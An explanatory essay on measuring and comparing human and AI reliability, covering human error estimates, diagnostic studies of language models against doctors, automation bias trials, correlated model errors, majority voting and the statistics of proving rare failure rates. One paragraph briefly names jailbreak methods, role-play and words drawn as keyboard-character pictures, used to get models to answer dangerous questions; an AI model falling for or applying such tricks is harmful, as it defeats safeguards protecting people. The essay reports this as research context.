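Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person will get a particular task wrong in particular conditions. Engineers use it for nuclear plants because they can't wait for thousands of accidents to learn how often staff make mistakes. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how these estimates are used to calculate a plant's total risk.

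One widely used method, HEART, dates from the 1980s. The analyst breaks a job into tasks and looks up a starting probability for each. Some of the values are:

| Type of task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
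| Routine, well practised and fast | 2% |
| Returning equipment to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar and well designed, with time to correct a mistake | 0.04% |

The analyst then multiplies the starting value by a factor for each condition that makes mistakes likelier:

(*m* − 1) × *a* + 1

*m* is the most the condition can multiply the risk by, and *a* is how fully the condition applies, from 0 to 1. For example, a technician who follows a checklist to reopen a valve after maintenance has a starting chance of error of 0.3%. A severe shortage of time can multiply the risk by up to 11, and if the analyst sets *a* at 0.4, the factor is 5. Inexperience can multiply it by up to 3, and an *a* of 0.5 makes that factor 2. The chance of error becomes 0.3% × 5 × 2, or 3%.

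A colleague who checks the valve may catch the mistake. If the colleague overlooks 10% of mistakes, the valve stays shut 0.3% of the time. But the checker may be in the same hurry, or may trust the technician. An older method, THERP, accounts for this by raising the chance that the second person fails too. If an independent checker would miss the mistake with probability *N*, a checker with high dependence misses it with probability (1 + *N*)/2. The 10% then becomes 55%, and the valve stays shut 1.65% of the time.

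These probabilities are much less solid than the chess results. Xiao and colleagues say that good data are scarce and that the methods still rely on experts' opinions. Two analysts could reasonably choose different values of *a* and so reach different estimates. The table is most useful for comparing error rates between tasks. By its figures, a person doing complex work errs 400 times as often as one doing a familiar task with time to correct mistakes.

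### Billions of decisions for each fatal mistake

Drivers and pilots seem far more reliable than anyone in that table. Alyssa Vance, whose essay *Humans are very reliable agents* is the source of the figure of one fatal error in 10 billion driving decisions, made similar estimates for other activities:

| Activity | Record | Assumed decisions | Fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
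| Airline flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights a year | 100 per flight | About 1 in a billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |

Vance calls these rough estimates. For driving she gives a success rate of 99.999999999%, which has one more nine than her own numbers support and so makes the failure rate ten times too low. The error hardly affects her argument, because she is comparing people with programs that fail once in 1,000 or once in 30,000 attempts.

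The more serious problem is that she counts deaths, while the programs' developers count wrong answers. Suppose a driver makes a small mistake in one decision out of 1,000, such as drifting towards the edge of the lane or noticing a brake light late. That driver is right 99.9% of the time, no better than a good program that reads handwritten digits. At 100 decisions per mile, the driver makes a mistake every ten miles, but driving is still safe because only one in 10 million of these mistakes kills anybody.

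Several things have to go wrong before a driving mistake kills someone. For example, the driver doesn't notice the car drifting, the next driver doesn't brake, the road has no hard shoulder, and the car doesn't protect the people inside. If four such safeguards worked independently, each would have to stop all but about one mistake in 56. Readers of the essay also credited the engineers who design roads and cars, and the institutions that stop errors from becoming disasters. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to correct it. If that is right and flights average two hours, airline pilots make 800 million errors a year, yet there are only a handful of fatal crashes.

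Vance's figure therefore measures drivers together with their cars, their roads and each other. It also can't be compared with the common statistic, reported by Xiao and colleagues, that the American road safety agency attributed 94% of crashes to driver error. That is a share of crashes, and it would be high even if drivers hardly ever made mistakes, because people do nearly all the driving. Xiao and colleagues also think that blaming "human error" hides other causes. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, the operators made mistakes while the control panel was giving them unclear signals.

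Doctors miss 11% of dangerous diseases, while drivers kill someone once in 100 million miles. This is partly because drivers have more chances to correct their mistakes. A driver who drifts sees the white line within a second, but a doctor who mistakes a spinal abscess for a strained back may not discover the error until the patient can't walk. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) illustrates the value of recovery with simple arithmetic. A person who fails 5% of the time, and fails to recover from 5% of those failures, has an overall failure rate of 0.25%. This assumes that whatever caused the first failure doesn't also make recovery less likely.

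They also argue that tests of single, one-way decisions understate how reliable people are. An AI could match a driver's 99.9% on such a test and still be much more dangerous on the road. An AI that made mistakes as often as the driver but never noticed them would lack one of the four safeguards and kill 56 times as many people.

### AI and doctors on the same cases

The most direct way to compare people with machines is to give both the same cases. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, and physicians, combined 83 studies of diagnosis by language models and similar systems, published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average. Seventeen of the studies also tested doctors:

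| Doctors | Their accuracy minus the AI's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The interval for non-experts is so wide that either they or the models could have been better by 14 points, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally good. Researchers often choose difficult cases for such tests, so the 52.1% is not an error rate for ordinary practice.

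Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because they used few cases or because nobody knew whether those cases were in the model's training data. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies didn't report their instructions to the model in a standard way, so the review couldn't estimate the benefit of better wording. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which developers have since replaced with much stronger models. The review is good evidence that the early models were worse than specialists, but it provides little evidence about current ones.

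A later system did better compared with doctors. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues) describes a test of a model in OpenAI's o1 series on the records of fewer than 100 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Given the notes available when each patient arrived, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases. Two senior doctors who read the same notes did so in roughly half. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, and emergency doctors normally see the patient as well as the notes.

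The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that measured what happened to patients and whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. It randomly divided about 106,000 Swedish women who came for breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms and one radiologist read each of the rest.

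| | Two radiologists | AI and one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 of 355 (74%) | 338 of 420 (80%) |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 93 | 82 |
| Healthy women called back, roughly | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether the AI group did worse, and it did not. The difference of 11 in the cancers found between screenings is too small to show that the AI prevented any. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly to cause harm. MASAI compared radiologists using an AI with radiologists working without one, so it can't show how the program would have done alone.

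### What makes a comparison fair

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a difference in scores between people and machines may reflect the test rather than the ability behind it. Some image-recognition programs confidently name an object when shown a pattern that looks to people like television static, but they had to choose from a fixed list of objects and could not answer "static". When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such an image, the people did much better than chance.

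Doctors can be at a similar disadvantage. In a trial of AMIE, a conversational system from Google, actors playing patients consulted either the system or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE did better, according to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*. But the consultations took place by text chat, which suits a language model and is unfamiliar to most doctors. The doctors couldn't examine the patients or hear them cough.

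A fair comparison between human experts and AI also requires giving the experts enough time and suitable tools. The internet chess players needed only about ten seconds on the clock to avoid most of the effect of time pressure, but someone interpreting a long medical record needs more. If the AI can search the web, the doctor should have the usual reference works.

The people also need to be good at the task and motivated to try. Replacing experts with non-experts would have erased most of the human advantage in Takita and colleagues' review. In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined 115 human baselines, the scores used to represent people in tests of AI, and found shortcomings in how researchers had produced them. They recommend reporting who took part, how participants were recruited and what instructions they received. A baseline from three volunteers would probably miss the kind of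 rare, very bad performer who made most of the false identifications in the fingerprint study.

Finally, the answer key has to be right. Chess and fingerprint researchers know the truth independently of the people they test, but many tests of medical diagnosis use other doctors' opinions as the key. Suppose a test asks a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans, and the key is wrong about 50 of them. A doctor who is right about every scan scores 95%. An AI that learned from similar opinions repeats 30 of the key's 50 mistakes and makes ten of its own on the other scans. It scores 97%, so the test ranks it above the doctor, even though it is right about only 96% of the scans.

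To learn whether a model reasons as well as a doctor from written notes, a researcher can give both the same notes. A hospital choosing between the two should test them under different conditions, letting the doctor examine the patient and the AI consult every record it can read in a minute.

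## Whether AI mistakes can be foreseen and caught

A doctor and an AI that make mistakes equally often can do different amounts of harm, because a hospital may be better at catching one's mistakes than the other's. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that this is the main problem with language models. They think AI mistakes differ from human ones more in their "weirdness" than in their frequency or severity.

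Human mistakes follow familiar patterns. They tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge, so a student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Someone who is bad at calculus is also likely to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Mistakes become more common when people are tired or distracted. Institutions have built checks around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one.

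Schneier and Sanders think language models' mistakes show much less of a pattern than people's do. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident either way.

When there isn't time to check everything, mistakes are easier to catch if they follow a known pattern. Suppose a clerk and an AI each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 invoices. Fifteen of the clerk's mistakes are in the 50 foreign-currency invoices, so a supervisor who checks only those 50 misses five mistakes. If the AI's mistakes are equally likely to be in any invoice, a supervisor who checks 50 will find one on average and miss 19.

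Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the models' strange behavior resembles people's. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. Many tricks for getting models to break their rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, would also work on people. Other tricks that work on models wouldn't fool a person. For example, one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

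They also exaggerate how random AI mistakes are. Models invent birthdays mostly for people whose birthdays rarely or never appear in their training data, and different models often give the same wrong answer to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues found that some newer agents also state their confidence more accurately. But knowing how people fail may not help anyone recognise the patterns in AI mistakes.

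### Predicting where a model will fail

People usually judge a new colleague by generalising from the first few tasks they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how well this works for language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

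The researchers then trained a small language model to predict people's estimates and compared the predictions with the real answers of eight larger models. For each question, the score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the predicted estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight *α* (alpha) is larger for a more cautious user. Someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of it has an *α* of 99, so wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, which makes 1 a perfect score. The table gives the results for three of the models, from the strongest to the weakest:

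| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the least cautious user and the worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this comparison is weak because the scores in the bottom row are close and each comes from only 500 pairs of questions.

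A person who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5 in every row, so for cautious users, people's estimates were worse than that. On questions that the models got wrong, people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. In one case, Llama-2 kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question.

A more capable model can be less useful if its users misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its owner uses it only for that, so every answer is right. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its owner assumes that it can do all three and uses it equally for each, so a third of its answers are wrong.

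The study has limits. People saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas someone who uses a model every day learns much more about it. All eight models are now out of date, and people have since had more time to learn how such systems fail.

### Do people and models fail on the same cases?

An AI mistake that nobody expected may still be easy to catch, as long as the person who checks the case doesn't make the same mistake. To find out how often people and machines fail together, researchers can't simply count how often they agree. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers therefore calculate error consistency, *κ* (kappa):

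*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two decision makers agree here when both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. If each is right 95% of the time, expected agreement is 90.5%. If they share half their mistakes, they agree on 95% of cases and *κ* is about 0.47. A *κ* of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases.

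*Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared the errors of people and image-recognition networks. Networks with different designs made very similar errors, but these overlapped with people's errors little more than would be expected by chance. Those networks are old and only recognised images, so the result may not hold for today's language models.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the assistant CORA, which searches medical texts before it answers and cites what it finds. It used Meta's Llama-4 Scout model. Forty-six doctors who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers.

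Before they saw CORA's answers, the doctors got 215 of 736 answers wrong. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 cases and that both were wrong in 44. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 27. The correlation between their errors is about 0.15, where 0 means independence, so the doctors and the model shared some blind spots, but not many.

When errors overlap so little, a pair can in principle do much better than either member alone:

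| Who answers | Share right |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| Someone who always knew which of the two to believe | 94.0% |

The doctors improved a great deal, but they would have done better by copying every answer from CORA. They finished with wrong answers to 84 questions that they or CORA had first answered correctly. In 61 of those cases they kept their own wrong answer although CORA's was right, and in the other 23 they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The questions came from public test sets that may have been in Llama-4's training data, so CORA's lead over the doctors might be smaller on real patients.

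### Automation bias

The 23 abandoned answers are the more worrying kind of failure, because the doctors would have been right without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An extreme example is a driver who follows satnav directions down a flight of steps.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect in 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for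 three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in marked the answers:

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

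The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. Other studies suggest that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people less accurate than they were without help.

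In Chanda and colleagues' study, much depended on CORA's citations. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and this judgement was a useful warning sign. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors usually gave way:

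| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch.

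The rate of automation bias depends on which decisions researchers count. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer in 3% of all decisions, but in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and reports a rate of about 7% of all 560 assessments, which is higher than the comparable 3%. The advice led experts to abandon 38 right judgements and correct only 29 wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

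Experienced radiologists catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic.

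Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found them nearly indistinguishable. The doctors with the chatbot apparently weren't copying its text, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

### Keeping people alert

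The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

People may also check less as the machine improves. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, whose byline also credits three AI tools, Stein argues that greater reliability can make automation bias worse because people come to see checking as a waste of time. Suppose an AI gets ten reports in 100 wrong and its user catches eight of them, so two get through. A new version gets only four wrong, but the user has become careless and catches one, so three get through. The new version is safer only if the user still catches more than half of its mistakes. Stein offers no measurements, so how far vigilance falls in practice is an open question.

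Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation didn't remove the effect.

A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves,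 so the three models had no particular tendency to share them. The models might be worse at spotting mistakes that language models naturally make.

Human review doesn't guarantee a better result, even when the reviewers are experts. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which doctors who used a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. In the latest trial, doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional reference works, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. These results make it plausible that supervision by doctors may sometimes lower accuracy, as a medical journal argues in a piece summarised by epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). However, the trials used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient can notice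 things that a written case leaves out.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts. The simplest version does each calculation three times and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

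3*p*² − 2*p*³

| Copies that vote | Chance that the majority is wrong, if each copy is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.02% |

The parts that count the votes can also fail, so von Neumann repeated the voting throughout the machine. He proved that this keeps errors under control if each part fails rarely enough and independently of the others.

The psychologist James Reason applied a related idea to accidents in hospitals, factories and aircraft. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. A shared cause can make several safeguards fail together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. If a patient's record gives the wrong weight, a prescribing program will calculate the wrong dose, and the pharmacist and nurse who check it using the same weight will think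 it is right.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses Reason's model to argue that researchers should test a person and an AI together. He was responding to a study that judged language models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a scientist notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both will miss 6%, compared with 20% for the scientist alone. He thinks their errors will be largely independent because a language model doesn't get tired or bored.

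This is a good argument for using an imperfect AI as an extra check, but it leaves out the harm done by false alarms, which Radpour treats as mere friction. Suppose ten of every 1,000 experiments are dangerous, and the AI flags seven of those ten along with 10% of the safe ones. Only seven of its 106 alarms are then real. A scientist who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the next real one. The 6% figure also assumes that the scientist and the AI make errors independently, and Radpour acknowledges that the danger is greatest when people defer to wrong advice.

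### When two checkers miss the same things

A simple formula shows how much shared blind spots matter. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of cases, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss a case is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both miss it if they fail independently, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. For two equally accurate checkers, *r* is the same number as *κ*. With a miss rate of 5%, the results are:

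| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 0.96% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses more than ten times as many cases as two independent checkers would. Replacing the second checker with one who overlooks half of all cases, but whose misses are independent, would catch slightly more. At the same correlation, Radpour's scientist and AI would together miss about 15% of hazards instead of 6%.

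Human experts' errors can be close to independent. Ulery's team estimated how often two fingerprint examiners would both rule out the right person, and the estimate implies a correlation of only about 0.04. A second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion may be less independent, for the same reason that doctors defer to a chatbot, so it makes sense for a checker to record an opinion before seeing anyone else's. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and some still gave up right answers, so recording an opinion first isn't enough by itself.

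### Shared mistakes between language models

A company that finds human checkers too slow or expensive may ask one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, with more wrong answers to choose from, pairs from a group of 349 models matched in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% by chance.

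Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had a similar design or size. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain this agreement, since two models that both gave the true answer would be marked as sharing an error. That would affect the best models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

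The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't go into the formula as *r*, because *r* depends on how often both are wrong. Both numbers matter to a company that uses disagreement as an alarm. Suppose two models are both wrong on 4% of questions. If they give the same answer on 60% of those, they make a shared mistake that raises no alarm on 2.4% of all questions. If they chose wrong answers at random, that share would be 1.3%.

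Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the work of others. Each marker gave weaker models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the marker's own company. A developer who relies on such marking should first check it against answers known to be right.

Shared mistakes can also spread across a whole society. When one recruiter misjudges an applicant, another company's recruiter may see the same application differently. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies hiring for the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the companies had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But an applicant whom one model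 wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere if the other companies' models make similar mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

The error-free Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues is the most impressive use of von Neumann's approach with a language model. If the model is right with probability *p* at each step, and an answer wins when it is *k* votes ahead, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

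(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a slightly larger lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves without an error |
|---|---|
| 2 votes | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 34% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% |
| 5 votes | 99.99% |

The experiment needed a lead of only three votes because the model's error rate was well below 1%. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, so long tasks need few extra votes per step.

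This worked partly because each request to the model covered a single move and contained only the winning strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. There was no long record of earlier work to cause errors, so the model's error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. Small steps also make voting practical. A model with 99% accuracy per move that had to write out 1,000 moves at once would get them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so correct answers would hardly ever collect enough votes.

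The errors also had to be mostly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, it did make repeated errors on a few moves. Unusually long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted replies hardly changed the average error rate, but it greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

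Above all, the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one, because voting favors whichever answer is most common. If the model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting makes the result worse. When an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the right one wins only 23% of the time, and when it must lead by ten, less than 2%. A task with a million steps would probably fail if even one step were like this.

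Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models. Schneier and Sanders similarly advise asking a model the same thing in several ways. Meyerson's team leaves open how many important tasks people can divide into steps this small and clear. In early trials, the team had models do the dividing themselves on multiplications of large numbers, with promising results.

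Paying a bill would be fairly easy to divide into steps. One could read the amount, another could find the matching order, and a third could compare the bank account with the supplier's records. Voting would catch an occasional misread digit. It would do much less against a forged invoice, because a forgery good enough to fool the model once will probably fool it on every vote, and may fool another company's model too. The company paying the bill would do better to phone the supplier on a number it already had, since the forger doesn't control who answers.

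## Whether high reliability can be shown before and during use

Before trusting the AI with real money, the company could test it on 1,000 old invoices. If all of them are handled correctly, the company can work out how often the AI might make mistakes, but it can't conclude that the AI never makes them.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

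(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An AI that got 1% of invoices wrong would have only a 0.004% chance of handling 1,000 correctly, so the company can rule out a rate that high. An AI that got 0.1% wrong would have a 37% chance, so the company can't rule that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

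After 1,000 correct payments, the AI could still be getting three in 1,000 wrong. The mistake that sends £1 million to a criminal once in 100,000 payments could easily not have happened yet, and the company would need 300,000 correct payments to rule out a rate that high.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
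| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Below 1 per billion hours (aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure) | 3 billion hours |

A single machine would take about 340,000 years to run for three billion hours. Even a fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years.

These numbers are minimums, because they apply only when the test produces no failures. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after two to about 6.3/*n*. The rule also holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. KataGo could have played a million ordinary games without losing a large ring of stones, but the resulting bound would not have applied to games against an opponent who set out to capture one.

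### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

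A safe fleet could easily fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of having none. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance of having none.

Since some deaths are likely, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. The number of deaths varies by chance, so if *x* deaths are expected, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√*x*, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of *x*. That share falls to 20% when *x* is 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

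| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row gives how far a fleet that really was 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it was safer at all. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles to prove this for deaths, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

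Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer can collect good evidence about them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. They recommended adding simulations, tests of selected situations and pilot schemes, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Why software is hard to prove reliable

Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

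Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and predict how reliable the program will become. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that this trend would continue and calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

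The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Three versions make three pairs, so the system will fail about once in 3.3 billion hours. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at this level either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might think the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

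Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a perfect test should reassure somebody who started with no opinion about a program. They calculated that after *T* hours without a failure, the chance of *t* more is

*T*/(*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the tester would have to run it for a billion hours first.

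Neither paper rules out extremely reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large failure in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were by running a great many of them. It is difficult to know that a new system is this reliable before people depend on it.

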